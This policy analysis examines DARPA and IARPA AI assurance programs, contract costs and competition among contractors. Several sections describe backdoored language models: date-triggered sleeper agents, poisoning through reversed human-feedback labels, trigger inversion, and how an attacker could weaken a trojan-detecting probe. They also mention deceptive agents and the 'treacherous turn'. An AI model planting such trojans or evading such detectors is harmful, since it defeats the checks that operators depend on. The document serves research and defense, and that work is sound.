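SC Media reports an estimate that CMMC compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion, but an organization can't work out its own cost from a national total. In this example, which uses invented figures, a nonprofit with ten employees wins a two-year award worth $1 million in total. Five of the employees work on the project, and the nonprofit starts without an approved accounting system, secure network or clearance.

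| Assumed expense | At the start | Each year | Two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting system and bookkeeping | $15,000 | $20,000 | $55,000 |
| Advice on contracts and export control | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Secure computers and network for five people | $60,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| A fifth of a security manager's time | – | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Secure room, secret computer and clearance paperwork | $100,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

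If the project is fundamental research, the nonprofit needs only the accounting and the advice, which cost $85,000, or 8.5 percent of the award. If the project involves CUI, the nonprofit also needs the secure network and part of a security manager's time, which raises the total to $285,000, or 28.5 percent. Leading a secret project raises the total to $485,000, or 48.5 percent. An outside cybersecurity assessment, assumed to cost $50,000, would add 5 percentage points.

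These percentages depend on the assumed costs. If the true costs are half as high, the CUI project would spend about 14 percent of the award on compliance, and if they are twice as high, 57 percent. Either way, a small organization is at a disadvantage, because many of the costs don't shrink with its size. Suppose a large contractor spends five times as much as the nonprofit on the same CUI protections, or $1,425,000, and divides it among 50 awards of $1 million. The cost per award is then $28,500, or less than 3 percent.

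The government may repay some of these costs as overhead, but the money still can't go to research. A fee would also help cover the costs. DARPA accepts a fee of 8.6 to 9.6 percent of costs on SABER's standard cost-type contracts. At 9 percent, the fee in a $1 million contract is about $83,000, less than a third of the assumed cost of handling CUI.

Timing may be an even bigger problem. The nonprofit would have to spend up to $185,000 at the start of a secret project, some of it before knowing whether it had won. It could use the same room and computers for a later bid, but a small organization may not be able to wait for one.

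### The case for the restrictions

The case for secrecy in SABER is strong. The program does not fix the weaknesses it finds, so an enemy could use a published attack before anyone had repaired the vehicle.

Cybersecurity rules for small contractors also make sense, because a thief who wants a weapon's design can steal it from whichever company protects it least. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues against loosening the standard now. Kirsten Davies, the current chief information officer, also considers cybersecurity critical, especially given the threat from advanced AI. But according to SC Media, she thinks CMMC relies too much on assessments that measure a contractor's security on a single day. If she is right, a small organization could pay for an expensive assessment that is a poor guide to its security six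 months later.

The accounting and conflict-of-interest rules protect the public from padded bills and rigged tests. Their costs seem easier to justify than a certificate's, since DARPA already spares small organizations some of the accounting burden by paying them fixed amounts.

SABER's review of every publication is harder to defend, at least for subcontractors. A university that improved a general attack method on public images would reveal nothing directly about a military vehicle, and under XAI's rules it could have published without review. DARPA may worry that even a general paper would show which attacks its red team finds promising. Reviewing papers one at a time is a reasonable response to that risk, but the burden on universities depends on how often DARPA refuses or delays publication.

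## Do these firms crowd out academic and alignment-focused groups?

When a university loses a DARPA competition to Lockheed Martin, Lockheed has crowded it out only if the university would have won without Lockheed competing. A university can lose money, which is the easiest loss to count, but it can also lose researchers to the firms or influence over a program's research questions. When research becomes secret, everyone outside the program loses access to it.

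The argument that firms crowd out other groups has three premises: the budget is fixed, so an award to one bidder leaves less for the rest; the groups that missed out were eligible, applied, and offered work good enough to win; and their research would have differed from the firm's in a way that mattered.

The first premise holds for DARPA as a whole in any one year but is weaker for a single program. DARPA reserved the right to fund any number of XAI proposals, so excluding a firm might only have left the program with one fewer team. In 2003 Anthony Tether, then DARPA's director, told Congress that the agency was "more idea limited right now than we are funding limited", according to the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005). Many computer scientists disagreed, saying that plenty of good ideas went unfunded.

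Even with a fixed budget, academic and alignment-focused groups usually lose less than the full award when a firm wins it. Suppose a firm wins $4 million and pays $1.6 million of it to university subcontractors, while a university that won the same award would have kept $3.6 million and paid the rest to a firm. Universities then receive $2 million less because the firm won, which is half the award.

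### Who held the awards

Gunning lists seven universities among the eleven leaders of XAI's developer teams: Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers. These universities led at least half of the teams in each of the program's problem areas. BBN's team was the only one under a defense prime.

The table extends the count to four other programs. It includes XAI's psychology team and the seven organizations that DARPA names as In the Moment performers, and it groups BBN with its owner, RTX.

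| Program | Universities | Nonprofit institutes | Defense primes | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| TrojAI | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| In the Moment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ASIMOV | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SABER (known awards) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Universities hold more of these awards than defense primes do, but only because of XAI. In the two older programs, XAI and TrojAI, universities held 7 of 16 awards and defense primes held 1. In the three newer programs, universities hold 2 of 18 and defense primes hold 6. One of those two universities, Maryland, only advises on policy, law and ethics.

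This shift is the best evidence in the award lists for crowding out, but it has other possible causes. The newer programs deal with battlefield triage, autonomous weapons and attacks on military vehicles, which suit defense companies better than the earlier work on explaining a classifier's output. SABER's clearance rules would have kept most universities from leading a team even if no defense prime had bid.

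No university led a team on TrojAI, but neither did a defense prime, so the primes can't have crowded universities out of that role. Three of the four lead contractors brought in universities as subcontractors, which suggests that IARPA or the universities themselves preferred to have another organization hold the lead contract.

The count leaves out GARD and Assured Autonomy, in which several universities supplied methods, and it gives small awards the same weight as large ones. It also leaves out subcontractors. In New York's Capital Region, CEG (2026) found that only 59.4 percent of DARPA awards over five years were lead awards, and the remaining $12 million went to local subcontractors.

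### Who wrote the TrojAI report

A list of lead contractors can leave out many of the academics who work on a program. As a rough indication, the final report on TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, lists 33 authors from the performer teams, 26 of whom worked at universities.

| Team | Authors from the lead contractor | Authors from universities |
|---|---|---|
| ARM | 1 | 8 |
| ICSI | 2 | 0 |
| Peraton | 1 | 10 |
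| SRI | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 26 |

No university is a lead contractor on TrojAI, but university researchers make up 79 percent of authors on the contractor side. The evaluation side has another 36 authors, half of them from laboratories that belong to Johns Hopkins or Carnegie Mellon and none from a company.

Authorship is a poor measure of how funding was divided, however. A professor may list several doctoral students, who cost much less than a company's engineers, while a company may leave out staff who managed the contract or maintained the software. For example, a lead contractor that kept $4 million of a $10 million award and had one of nine authors would have 40 percent of the money but only 11 percent of the authors. The author list is better evidence of who took part, and it suggests that TrojAI drew academics into the work.

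Bringing researchers into these programs can also crowd out their other work. A professor who spends four years on trojan detection for IARPA has less time for other questions, and a student trained on that project may go on to work for the lead contractor. Author lists don't show what these people would otherwise have studied.

### Where DARPA's money goes

The US government publishes spending by type of performer for DARPA as a whole. The table comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation* and covers fiscal year 2024. Government laboratories, federally funded centers and foreign organizations received the rest.

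| Type of work | Total | Businesses | Higher education | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | $352 million | 45% | 36% | 11% |
| Applied research | $1,457 million | 62% | 20% | 4% |
| Experimental development | $2,367 million | 78% | 10% | 2% |
| All | $4,177 million | 70% | 16% | 3% |

Businesses get more than four times as much as universities, but the figures don't separate defense primes from chip makers, software firms or small research contractors. The university share includes university-affiliated research centers such as the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so ordinary academic departments get less than 16 percent.

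The university share has fallen slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) put it at 18 percent in fiscal 2020, when businesses had 62 percent. By 2024, the business share had risen about 8 percentage points, while the university share had fallen roughly 2 points and that of the government's own laboratories closer to 4. In dollars not adjusted for inflation, universities received $668 million in 2020, $653 million in 2024 and $719 million in 2025, according to the center's *Preliminary Department of Defense obligations for research, development, test, and evaluation*.

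University funding from DARPA may depend more on the kind of work the agency buys than on who bids for it. If universities kept their 2024 shares of basic research and development funding, moving $100 million from development to basic research would give them about $26 million more.

A shift away from basic research at DARPA would hurt universities even if no firm outbid them. Basic research grew from 3 percent of the agency's funding in 1996 to 15 percent in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, but made up only 8 percent of its obligations in 2024. The 2021 and 2024 figures come from sources that measure spending differently, so some of that drop may not be real.

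### The fight over computer science funding

DARPA has faced this accusation before. In 2005, after years of complaints from computer scientists, it gave the Senate figures showing that its computer science funding had risen from $546 million in fiscal 2001 to $583 million in 2004. Over the same period, its computer science funding for universities had fallen from $214 million to $123 million, or from 39 to 21 percent of the total.

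DARPA's explanation, which the House Committee on Science published, shows where most of the money went. The row above the total is the amount left after subtracting the areas DARPA named.

| University funding by area | 2001 | 2004 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $67 million | $14 million | –$53 million |
| Intelligent software | $28 million | $8 million | –$20 million |
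| Information assurance (computer security) | $20 million | $4 million | –$16 million |
| Asymmetric threats (mainly terrorism) | $11–12 million | 0 | –$11–12 million |
| Everything else | about $88 million | about $97 million | about +$9 million |
| Total | $214 million | $123 million | –$91 million |

More than half of the decline came from high-performance computing, where DARPA had moved from research to building a supercomputer. Most of that money went to computer makers such as Sun, IBM and Cray. Congress ended the work on asymmetric threats. DARPA said the tools in intelligent software had matured and moved into military applications.

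Computer security is the closest parallel to AI assurance. DARPA classified more computer security research, and universities generally don't do classified work. DARPA also said that classified spending on computer science as a whole had risen markedly and that universities had received none of it.

The Network Embedded Systems Technology program, which developed networks of small sensors that could find enemy tanks and soldiers, shows how a defense company can replace a university. The New York Times reported in 2005 that DARPA had cut back or ended the work on as many as five campuses and moved it to military contractors. DARPA replied that universities had received $26.1 million from the program, 39 percent more than it had planned. But it also said that defense contractors would do the next, classified phase, and that it expected many of the university researchers to become their subcontractors.

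That program also became less open. Deborah Estrin of UCLA said that DARPA had asked researchers to remove all public links to software from the program. At Berkeley, Edward Lee agreed not to publish a final report, even though the data was already widely available. Separately, the internet pioneer Leonard Kleinrock turned down DARPA money because the agency insisted that his graduate assistants be US citizens. His case shows why a university's absence from a program is hard to interpret, since DARPA may have wanted to fund the work and the researcher may have refused the terms.

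Tether denied that DARPA was unfriendly to universities. He said the agency gave them about $450 million a year directly across all fields, about 20 percent of its budget. Another $75 million reached them through subcontracts in 2003. The computer science figures left out subcontracts because they counted only awards that universities led. Universities may therefore have lost less than $91 million, especially in high-performance computing, where DARPA said they still had subcontracts.

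Tether also told the House committee that money had moved toward multidisciplinary work. Harsha (2005), in *Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus*, points out that this differed from the reasons DARPA had given the Senate. Harsha wrote for the Computing Research Association, which represented the researchers, and reported that they took the Senate figures as a concession. Both explanations could be true, but only the one given to the Senate came with figures for each area.

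The dispute had effects beyond DARPA. Applications to the National Science Foundation's computing division more than doubled between 2000 and 2004, and the share it funded fell to 16 percent, the lowest in the foundation. The House committee couldn't tell how much of this came from researchers leaving DARPA, because the top computer science departments had also hired 27 percent more faculty.

AI assurance has followed a similar path. GARD was open, and companies such as Google and Intel worked on it alongside universities. SABER is partly classified, and two defense primes hold awards. In both periods, the government first decided to classify the work, and companies with clearances then benefited. Whether universities lose overall depends on whether DARPA starts new open programs as old ones become classified. In 2005, the researchers complained mainly that DARPA hadn't started enough new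 open programs.

### Whether defense money attracts other research

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied a broader version of the question. It examined how private research spending changes when a government pays for more research in an industry or firm, using changes in defense research to help separate cause from effect. It found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research, an effect called "crowding in". Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

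If an industry does $1 billion of research with government money and $2 billion with its own, another $100 million from the government would lead it to spend another $100–120 million of its own. Total research funding in the economy is therefore not fixed, even if DARPA's budget is.

This finding gives the firms' defenders only limited support because it concerns companies' own spending and doesn't show that universities or nonprofits gain anything. Extra spending could even hurt these groups in the short run. Training AI researchers takes years, so if defense contracts lead firms to hire more of them, universities may have to pay more or hire fewer. The study measured research spending, so it can't show whether universities lost staff.

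### Alignment-focused groups

No organization whose stated purpose is AI alignment appears among the 34 award holders. The older programs came too early for METR and FAR.AI, founded in 2022, and Apollo Research, founded in 2023. Bidding closed in 2016 for XAI and in 2019 for TrojAI. Of the programs in the table, only ASIMOV and SABER began after all three groups were founded.

A few older groups could have bid. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, but its mathematical work on idealized agents was very different from the user studies that XAI required. Others are part of universities, such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened in 2016. Any DARPA money the center received would be listed under Berkeley, so a table of award holders can hide alignment research as well as academic research.

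Award lists name winners, so they can't show whether an alignment-focused group ever applied and lost. The absence of these groups has several possible explanations, which would call for different remedies:

- DARPA may have rejected them. A list of losing bidders would show this, and reviewers' comments might show whether a firm had taken their place.
- The rules may have kept them out. SABER requires clearances and excludes foreign organizations, which would have been a problem for Apollo Research, a London group. ASIMOV is public and has an Australian university among its performers, as DARPA announced.
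- They may not have wanted to do military work. SABER pays for attacks on AI systems and ASIMOV concerns autonomous weapons, and some researchers would refuse either on principle.
- They may have had better options. Philanthropic foundations have paid for much alignment research, usually with fewer reporting requirements than a defense contract.

The last explanation has become more plausible in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Groups that worry about the most capable models need access to those models. A TrojAI contract would have given them models with at most 9 billion parameters, and SABER excludes large language models.

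These agreements also weaken the claim that losing a DARPA award shuts a group out of AI assurance, though the group may still lose something. An AI company can end an agreement or restrict what evaluators publish, and it has little reason to give evaluators access to military systems. If alignment-focused groups stay out of defense programs, for whatever reason, few people in those programs will be looking for deception by the AI system itself.

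### Trojan research outside TrojAI

Trojan research is the best test of whether outside groups needed an award, because several studied trojans without one. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022 and 2023, set problems much like those in IARPA's TrojAI program. Its organizers included researchers from the University of Illinois and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022, entrants could also compete to make trojans that were hard to detect, which was the evaluation team's job in TrojAI.

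Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* came out in January 2024, three months before the TrojAI round in which the best detectors got perfect scores on language models. Its models wrote vulnerable code when triggered by a date, which is closer to what alignment researchers fear than the models in that round, whose triggers were fixed phrases and sentences. An AI company had therefore reached the harder problem first, without needing IARPA funding.

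Work also passed between the two communities. TrojAI's evaluators studied a language model that outside researchers had poisoned through human feedback for a 2024 competition hosted by a laboratory at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. An attacker who reverses some of those judgments can teach a model to give harmful answers whenever a trigger appears. Reese and colleagues describe comparing the model's behavior on a prompt with and without the trigger, and conclude that its harmful answer depended heavily on the trigger.

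The evaluators themselves entered another 2024 competition, part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It aimed to make recovered triggers understandable to people. Trigger inversion often produces a smear of color that works as a trigger but that an analyst can't interpret. Competitors received an image classifier with 16 trojans, including four whose triggers the organizers kept secret. A hundred people looked at each recovered trigger and chose what it showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

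The evaluators' entry, FEUD, searched for an image patch that pushed the classifier toward the attacker's answer, used a second model to describe the patch in words, and gave both to an image generator, which produced a cleaner picture. FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition.

| Type of trigger | Examples | Average recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Patch added to the picture | Smiley face, clownfish | 59% |
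| Object in the scene | Fork, sandwich | 63% |
| Change of visual style | Jaguar spots, wood grain | 12.5% |

The averages cover the 12 triggers that competitors knew about. FEUD did well on some patches and objects, but its pictures of style triggers were no more useful than guessing. Most other competitors also struggled with style triggers, so this looks like a hard problem that neither community had solved.

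The competitions show that groups without a contract could do useful trojan research and that TrojAI's evaluators paid attention to it. TrojAI's own test was also open but attracted fewer outsiders than IARPA had hoped. The firms with contracts did nothing to stop outsiders from taking part. A more likely obstacle is that outsiders had to adapt to each new round without the pay and steady support that contractors received.

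### Who chooses the questions

At DARPA, the program manager has more influence over a program's agenda than any performer, though a firm could influence it even when universities do most of the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, managers create programs and play the main role in choosing projects, and they can do so without the panels of outside reviewers that the National Science Foundation uses. Current and former managers also help recruit new ones, and critics worry that this limits the choice to one network of researchers.

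That network includes the firms. David Gunning, who created XAI, had worked at PARC, which led one of the program's teams. Matt Turek, who took over XAI and later managed In the Moment, came to DARPA from Kitware, which has worked on both programs. These ties aren't evidence of favoritism, and a manager who knew nobody in the field would be worse. But an alignment-focused group with no former colleagues at DARPA has less chance to shape a program before the call for proposals comes out.

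The managers' views on the risks of advanced AI mattered too. In their 2021 review of XAI, Gunning, Turek and their co-authors wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". They were contrasting this with the excited press coverage of 2015, and XAI aimed to help users of ordinary systems. Still, people who thought this way were unlikely to ask bidders to study deception or loss of control. DARPA has since changed at least its language, and now presents In the Moment as research on aligning "super intelligence".

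TrojAI's managers moved closer to the alignment groups' concerns over time. The program's original purpose was to catch sabotage by an outside enemy, which left little room for work on reasoning models, AI agents or the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to do otherwise. Reese and colleagues say all three need more work, and they acknowledge that AI agents might themselves behave deceptively.

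The hardest premise to test is that another kind of team would have produced more valuable results. In TrojAI, detectors from several teams worked better together than those from any one team, so an unusual approach can be worth funding even if it doesn't perform best on its own. But the comparison was between teams, and all except one combined a lead contractor with universities, so it can't show what an alignment-focused group would have added.

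A later experiment suggests that changing what a program tests can matter as much as adding a different team. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, part of the evaluation team, tried the performers' detectors on models whose triggers worked less reliably than the program's rules required. On an earlier round of question-answering models, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. But on 12 large language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 in the official round varied widely, and the worst did little better than random guessing. The program already had the people and models to discover this, but its official test had left out trojans with less reliable triggers.

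## Do these firms carry results into deployed systems?

In March 2024, as DARPA's robustness program, GARD, was ending, Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* called this a transition, which is also DARPA's word for it. But an office can receive test software and never run it on a weapon. "Transition" can mean any of four steps:

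- Delivery: a performer releases code, data or a method that others can use.
- Adoption: a government test office adds the tool to its own collection and pays someone to maintain it.
- Use in a fielding decision: testers run the tool on a particular system, and the result helps decide whether troops get that system.
- Operation: the method runs inside a fielded system, as a monitor that stops a vehicle would.

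Not every result needs to go through all four. Test software serves its purpose once it informs fielding decisions, but a safety monitor has to be in operation to be of any use. The table shows how far each program's results have gone, according to published accounts.

| Result | Developers | Furthest step documented |
|---|---|---|
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Adoption |
| Armory and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Two Six Technologies; IBM | Adoption |
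| CAMEL's explanation software | Charles River Analytics | Delivery, followed by a Navy award for related tools |
| TrojAI's test models | The evaluation team | Delivery, with reuse by outside researchers |
| TrojAI's detectors | SRI, Purdue and others | Delivery |
| Assured Autonomy's monitors and planners | Collins, Boeing, HRL and universities | Delivery, with demonstrations on test vehicles |
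| In the Moment's triage software | Kitware and others | Delivery, with trials in the UK |
| SABER's attack tools | Lockheed Martin, BAE Systems, Kitware and others | None yet; work runs to 2028 |

The rows for companies' own vehicles are the least certain, because a company doesn't have to announce what it puts in its products.

### From DARPA to the Pentagon's AI office

The XAI Toolkit has the best-documented path. Kitware took part in DARPA's explainable AI program from 2017 and used a one-year follow-on to build the first version of the toolkit, according to Kitware (2023). The firm won $1.7 million from the Pentagon for test software in December 2023, and Kitware (2024) announced another $2.2 million in November 2024.

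Both awards are part of CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that makes existing research tools reliable and easy enough for Pentagon testers to use. The money also funded work other than DARPA's results. The first award was for software that simulates changes in a camera's settings, such as focal length, to test whether a model still finds objects. This software became the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which grew out of work with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024). The second award covered both toolkits.

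Two GARD tools, Armory and IBM's toolbox of attacks and defenses, took a similar route and became part of JATIC's collection. IBM then worked with JATIC on a hardened version of the toolbox for military uses such as drones and surveillance, as *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes.

The slides of CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, from 2024, list eleven tools from seven developers.

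| Developer | Tools | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MORSE Corp | 3 | Dividing data fairly, finding wrong labels, writing test reports |
| Kitware | 2 | Heat maps that explain a model's output; simulated sensor changes |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 2 | Altered test images; common formats that let the tools work together |
| IBM | 1 | Adversarial attacks and defenses |
| Two Six Technologies | 1 | Testbed for adversarial attacks |
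| ARiA | 1 | Measures of how datasets differ or drift |
| Quansight | 1 | General data science platform |

None of the seven is a defense prime, which is some evidence against the claim that primes are needed to carry results forward. The evidence is limited because primes had played little part in XAI or GARD and so had contributed little that JATIC could adopt. JATIC also needed software libraries that testers could easily install and combine, which Kitware routinely makes.

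Adoption does not show that a tool helps people. The XAI Toolkit produces saliency maps, and SRI found in experiments that a similar display did little for users on its own and often misled them. Test engineers may get more out of such maps than the online workers in those studies did. Kitware has suggested using them to show why a model fails when the sensor settings change, which is a narrower task than predicting a model's answers.

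### Looking for users

JATIC's scope limits what its tools can contribute to a fielding decision. CDAO divides AI testing into four levels: the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the system with its human operators, and the system and operators together on realistic missions against realistic adversaries. JATIC covers only the first level, and it started with software that classifies images or finds objects in them.

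A hypothetical example shows how much the other levels can matter. A model finds 95 of 100 vehicles in test photographs. On the drone, a weak video link blurs the picture and the model finds 80. The operator, tired of false alarms, acts on only 60 of those. JATIC's tools could measure the model's performance on the test photographs, and could estimate the effect of the blur if someone simulated it, but they would not measure the operator's behavior.

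CDAO appears to have tested real systems. Its slides include lessons from supporting various AI programs, including the advice that a team's first choice of metrics will be wrong. *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*, by Elliot and Mehmood, offers lessons from testing "critical AI systems", such as how to measure changes in data over time. Neither source names a system or a fielding decision that depended on a JATIC tool.

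In November 2024, Kitware said its new award would support efforts to move the tools into more operational environments and increase adoption across the Pentagon, which suggests that use in deployed systems was still some way off. Kitware's *GEOINT Symposium 2026* (2026) shows the company still demonstrating the Natural Robustness Toolkit on overhead imagery. Kitware also presented MAGNET, an open-source toolkit from DARPA's AIQ program for predicting how models will perform, so that program has delivered a tool too.

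CDAO's *Analytic Tools* web page, which predates the office's renaming in November 2026, lists JATIC as a current program but gives no number of users. It reports more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, a search engine for policy documents. The comparison proves little because a tool for specialist testers would have far fewer users than a search engine, but CDAO would probably have published JATIC's number if it were impressive.

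Pentagon rules encourage the use of such tools but don't guarantee it. According to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), two general instructions require programs to plan their software testing, and one of them favors reusable test scripts and libraries like JATIC's. AI-specific details, such as how to test a model across operating conditions, come from CDAO's supplemental guidance. JATIC could therefore help a program manager follow that guidance, but the manager would still need staff who can run the tools and interpret the results.

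### The test offices in 2026

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons before the military fields them, lost much of its workforce in 2025. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Department of War budget tables show the account for operational testing falling from $336 million in fiscal 2026 to a requested $112 million in 2027, though some of that work may have moved to other accounts.

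CDAO has changed too, eliminating its chief technology officer's directorate, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* reported from the fiscal 2026 budget. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows a budget line for responsible AI and assurance falling from $9.3 million in 2025 to a request of zero for 2026. The budget describes this as consolidation, so the work may continue under another heading. It is also unclear whether that line ever funded JATIC.

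On November 13, 2026, CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs will continue and names two, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, but not JATIC. Outsiders can no longer look up who is responsible for assurance. An organization chart from CDAO (2025) shows a deputy for acquisition and assurance, but by late November 2026 the office's website listed only its head and principal deputy, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

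The new name comes from a September executive order that directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing. The order probably also explains why DARPA describes In the Moment as research on aligning "super intelligence", so the phrase is poor evidence that DARPA has taken up the concerns of alignment-focused groups.

In March 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for test tools. Its Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared "evaluation harness" to test vendors' AI, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). The system must simulate failing networks and run automated attacks, including adversarial prompts, without favoring any vendor, according to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models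 work as planned* (2026).

MYSTIC DEPOT shows that there is demand for assurance and suggests that JATIC was not enough. JATIC started with image models, whereas adversarial prompts target language models. Some of JATIC's parts could still go into the new system, since most of the developers publish their code.

### What became of TrojAI's work

Of the trojan detection program's outputs, its data has so far been the most successful outside the program. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the teams had produced more than 150 publications. He also said that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in the UK, who had no part in the program, had used its data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents trained by trial and error. The evaluation team that built the data included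 no companies.

In an interview, Reese hoped that the detectors would lead to commercial antivirus software for AI models, or to an independent laboratory that certifies models before the government buys them. Reese could not promise that any of the teams would start companies, but said some might. The program's final report, published a year later, names no agency that has adopted a detector. Reese and colleagues write that other DARPA and IARPA programs are looking to continue the work, so the next user may be another research program.

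The detectors' technical limits are enough to explain a delay. The detectors worked well despite changes in a model's design or source data, but they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, training length, model accuracy and trigger features, and a buyer of someone else's model may not know any of these.

Trojans are also much rarer in practice than in the program's tests, where about half the models had one. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of trojaned and clean models, 95 percent of its alarms are correct. But if a government office screens 10,000 models and 20 have trojans, the detector catches 19 and raises 499 false alarms, so fewer than 4 percent of its alarms are correct. The office would need a way to investigate each alarm with little effort, or a much lower false alarm rate.

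Two of TrojAI's later methods look closer to practical use. One doesn't need a collection of similar models. Instead, it trains several smaller "student" models to imitate the suspect model and compares them statistically with it, because a trojaned model tends to differ from its students more than a clean one does.

The other is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to estimate whether a trojan is active. It could run alongside a model in use, which would count as operation. Its ROC-AUC averaged 0.998 on trojans whose harmful text always came straight after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when that text could appear anywhere later in the passage. An attacker could therefore make the probe less reliable by varying where the harmful text appears. Training a probe also requires examples of the trojan at work, which a defender doesn't have without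 first finding the trigger.

### Methods meant for vehicles, and products for sale

Assured Autonomy's monitors and controllers were meant for deployed systems, since they are useful only on board. The Pentagon's AI center, which was supposed to release the program's toolbox, later became part of CDAO. However, none of the eleven tools in CDAO's JATIC collection comes from the program's named teams. A likely reason is that JATIC focuses on image models, and a monitor that tracks an aircraft's position does not fit.

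Collins, an RTX business that makes avionics, is well placed to put such a monitor on an aircraft, but the published accounts of its taxiing work describe only experiments. That should not count heavily against Collins, because certifying new aircraft software can take many years. The same goes for Boeing, whose researchers said its collision-avoidance system still needed a monitor of its own.

One defense prime, Lockheed Martin, sells AI assurance as a product. In December 2024 it launched a subsidiary, Astris AI, to sell tools for building and managing "high-assurance" AI to other defense contractors and commercial companies. Astris probably did not result from the DARPA programs covered here, because Lockheed's ASIMOV contract was new that month and its SABER contract was more than a year away. Astris might still one day turn Lockheed's DARPA work into products.

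RTX's researchers at BBN published their explanation work, including the poor results, and their account also mentions no product. BAE's SABER contract runs until January 2028, so it is too early to expect anything from it.

### What secrecy could hide

JATIC is a public program whose managers want more users, so the absence of a named success is mild evidence that it has had few. The lack of public adopters of TrojAI detectors is almost no evidence about whether intelligence agencies use them. IARPA leaves deployment to those agencies, which would have good reason to hide their use of a detector, since an enemy who knew which one they used could design a trojan to get past it.

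In a third case, Lockheed or Boeing could build a method from one of these programs into an aircraft and keep it as a trade secret. The same secrecy would hide a method that a product team tried and abandoned, so the unseen work that defenders of the primes sometimes point to could include failures as easily as successes.

SABER may be the first of these programs to produce tools that directly inform fielding decisions, because it targets systems close to military use. But because it limits publication, the public may never learn whether the results delayed or changed a vehicle.

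### What helps a DARPA result reach users

GAO tried to measure DARPA's success at transition in *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015). It could not give a reliable rate for the 150 programs that DARPA had completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, because the agency defined and recorded transitions inconsistently. GAO's auditors therefore examined ten programs in detail and found four factors that helped:

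- military or commercial demand for the technology
- a link to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest
- close work with the future user
- clear technical goals that the program achieved

GAO considered the first two factors the most important. None of the four concerns the kind of company that does the research, although a large company may find it easier to work closely with a military user. Ten programs are too few to show that any factor causes success.

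The XAI Toolkit fits this pattern. Before building JATIC, CDAO had a study that found widespread interest in shared test tools among Pentagon programs. DARPA's interest lasted long enough for a follow-on, and Kitware worked directly for the office that adopted the toolkit. TrojAI had clear goals and a strict test, but its final report doesn't identify a particular office that was waiting for a detector.

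In a CSIS interview, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Turek gave another reason for caution about the primes, saying that the quickest way into the Pentagon is sometimes to sell a technology commercially first. A company with other customers can afford to maintain its software, while a tool that only the military uses depends on a yearly budget for upkeep. DARPA had also passed algorithms for spotting manipulated images to the Pentagon's AI center for assessment and demonstration, but this was not a decision to field them.

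### The argument for integrators

The argument for giving assurance work to defense primes and other large integrators is that they own the platforms, their research units pass results to their product units, and military AI runs on those products.

The first premise is often true, and it matters most for operation. A university can publish a monitor for an aircraft, but only someone with access to the aircraft's software can install it. The best example, from outside these programs, is a system Lockheed Martin worked on with the Air Force and NASA that takes control of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force began fielding it in 2014 and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system uses the same logic as Collins's taxiing monitors, but its main controller is a person and its backup contains no learned components, so it avoids the hardest part of assuring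 AI.

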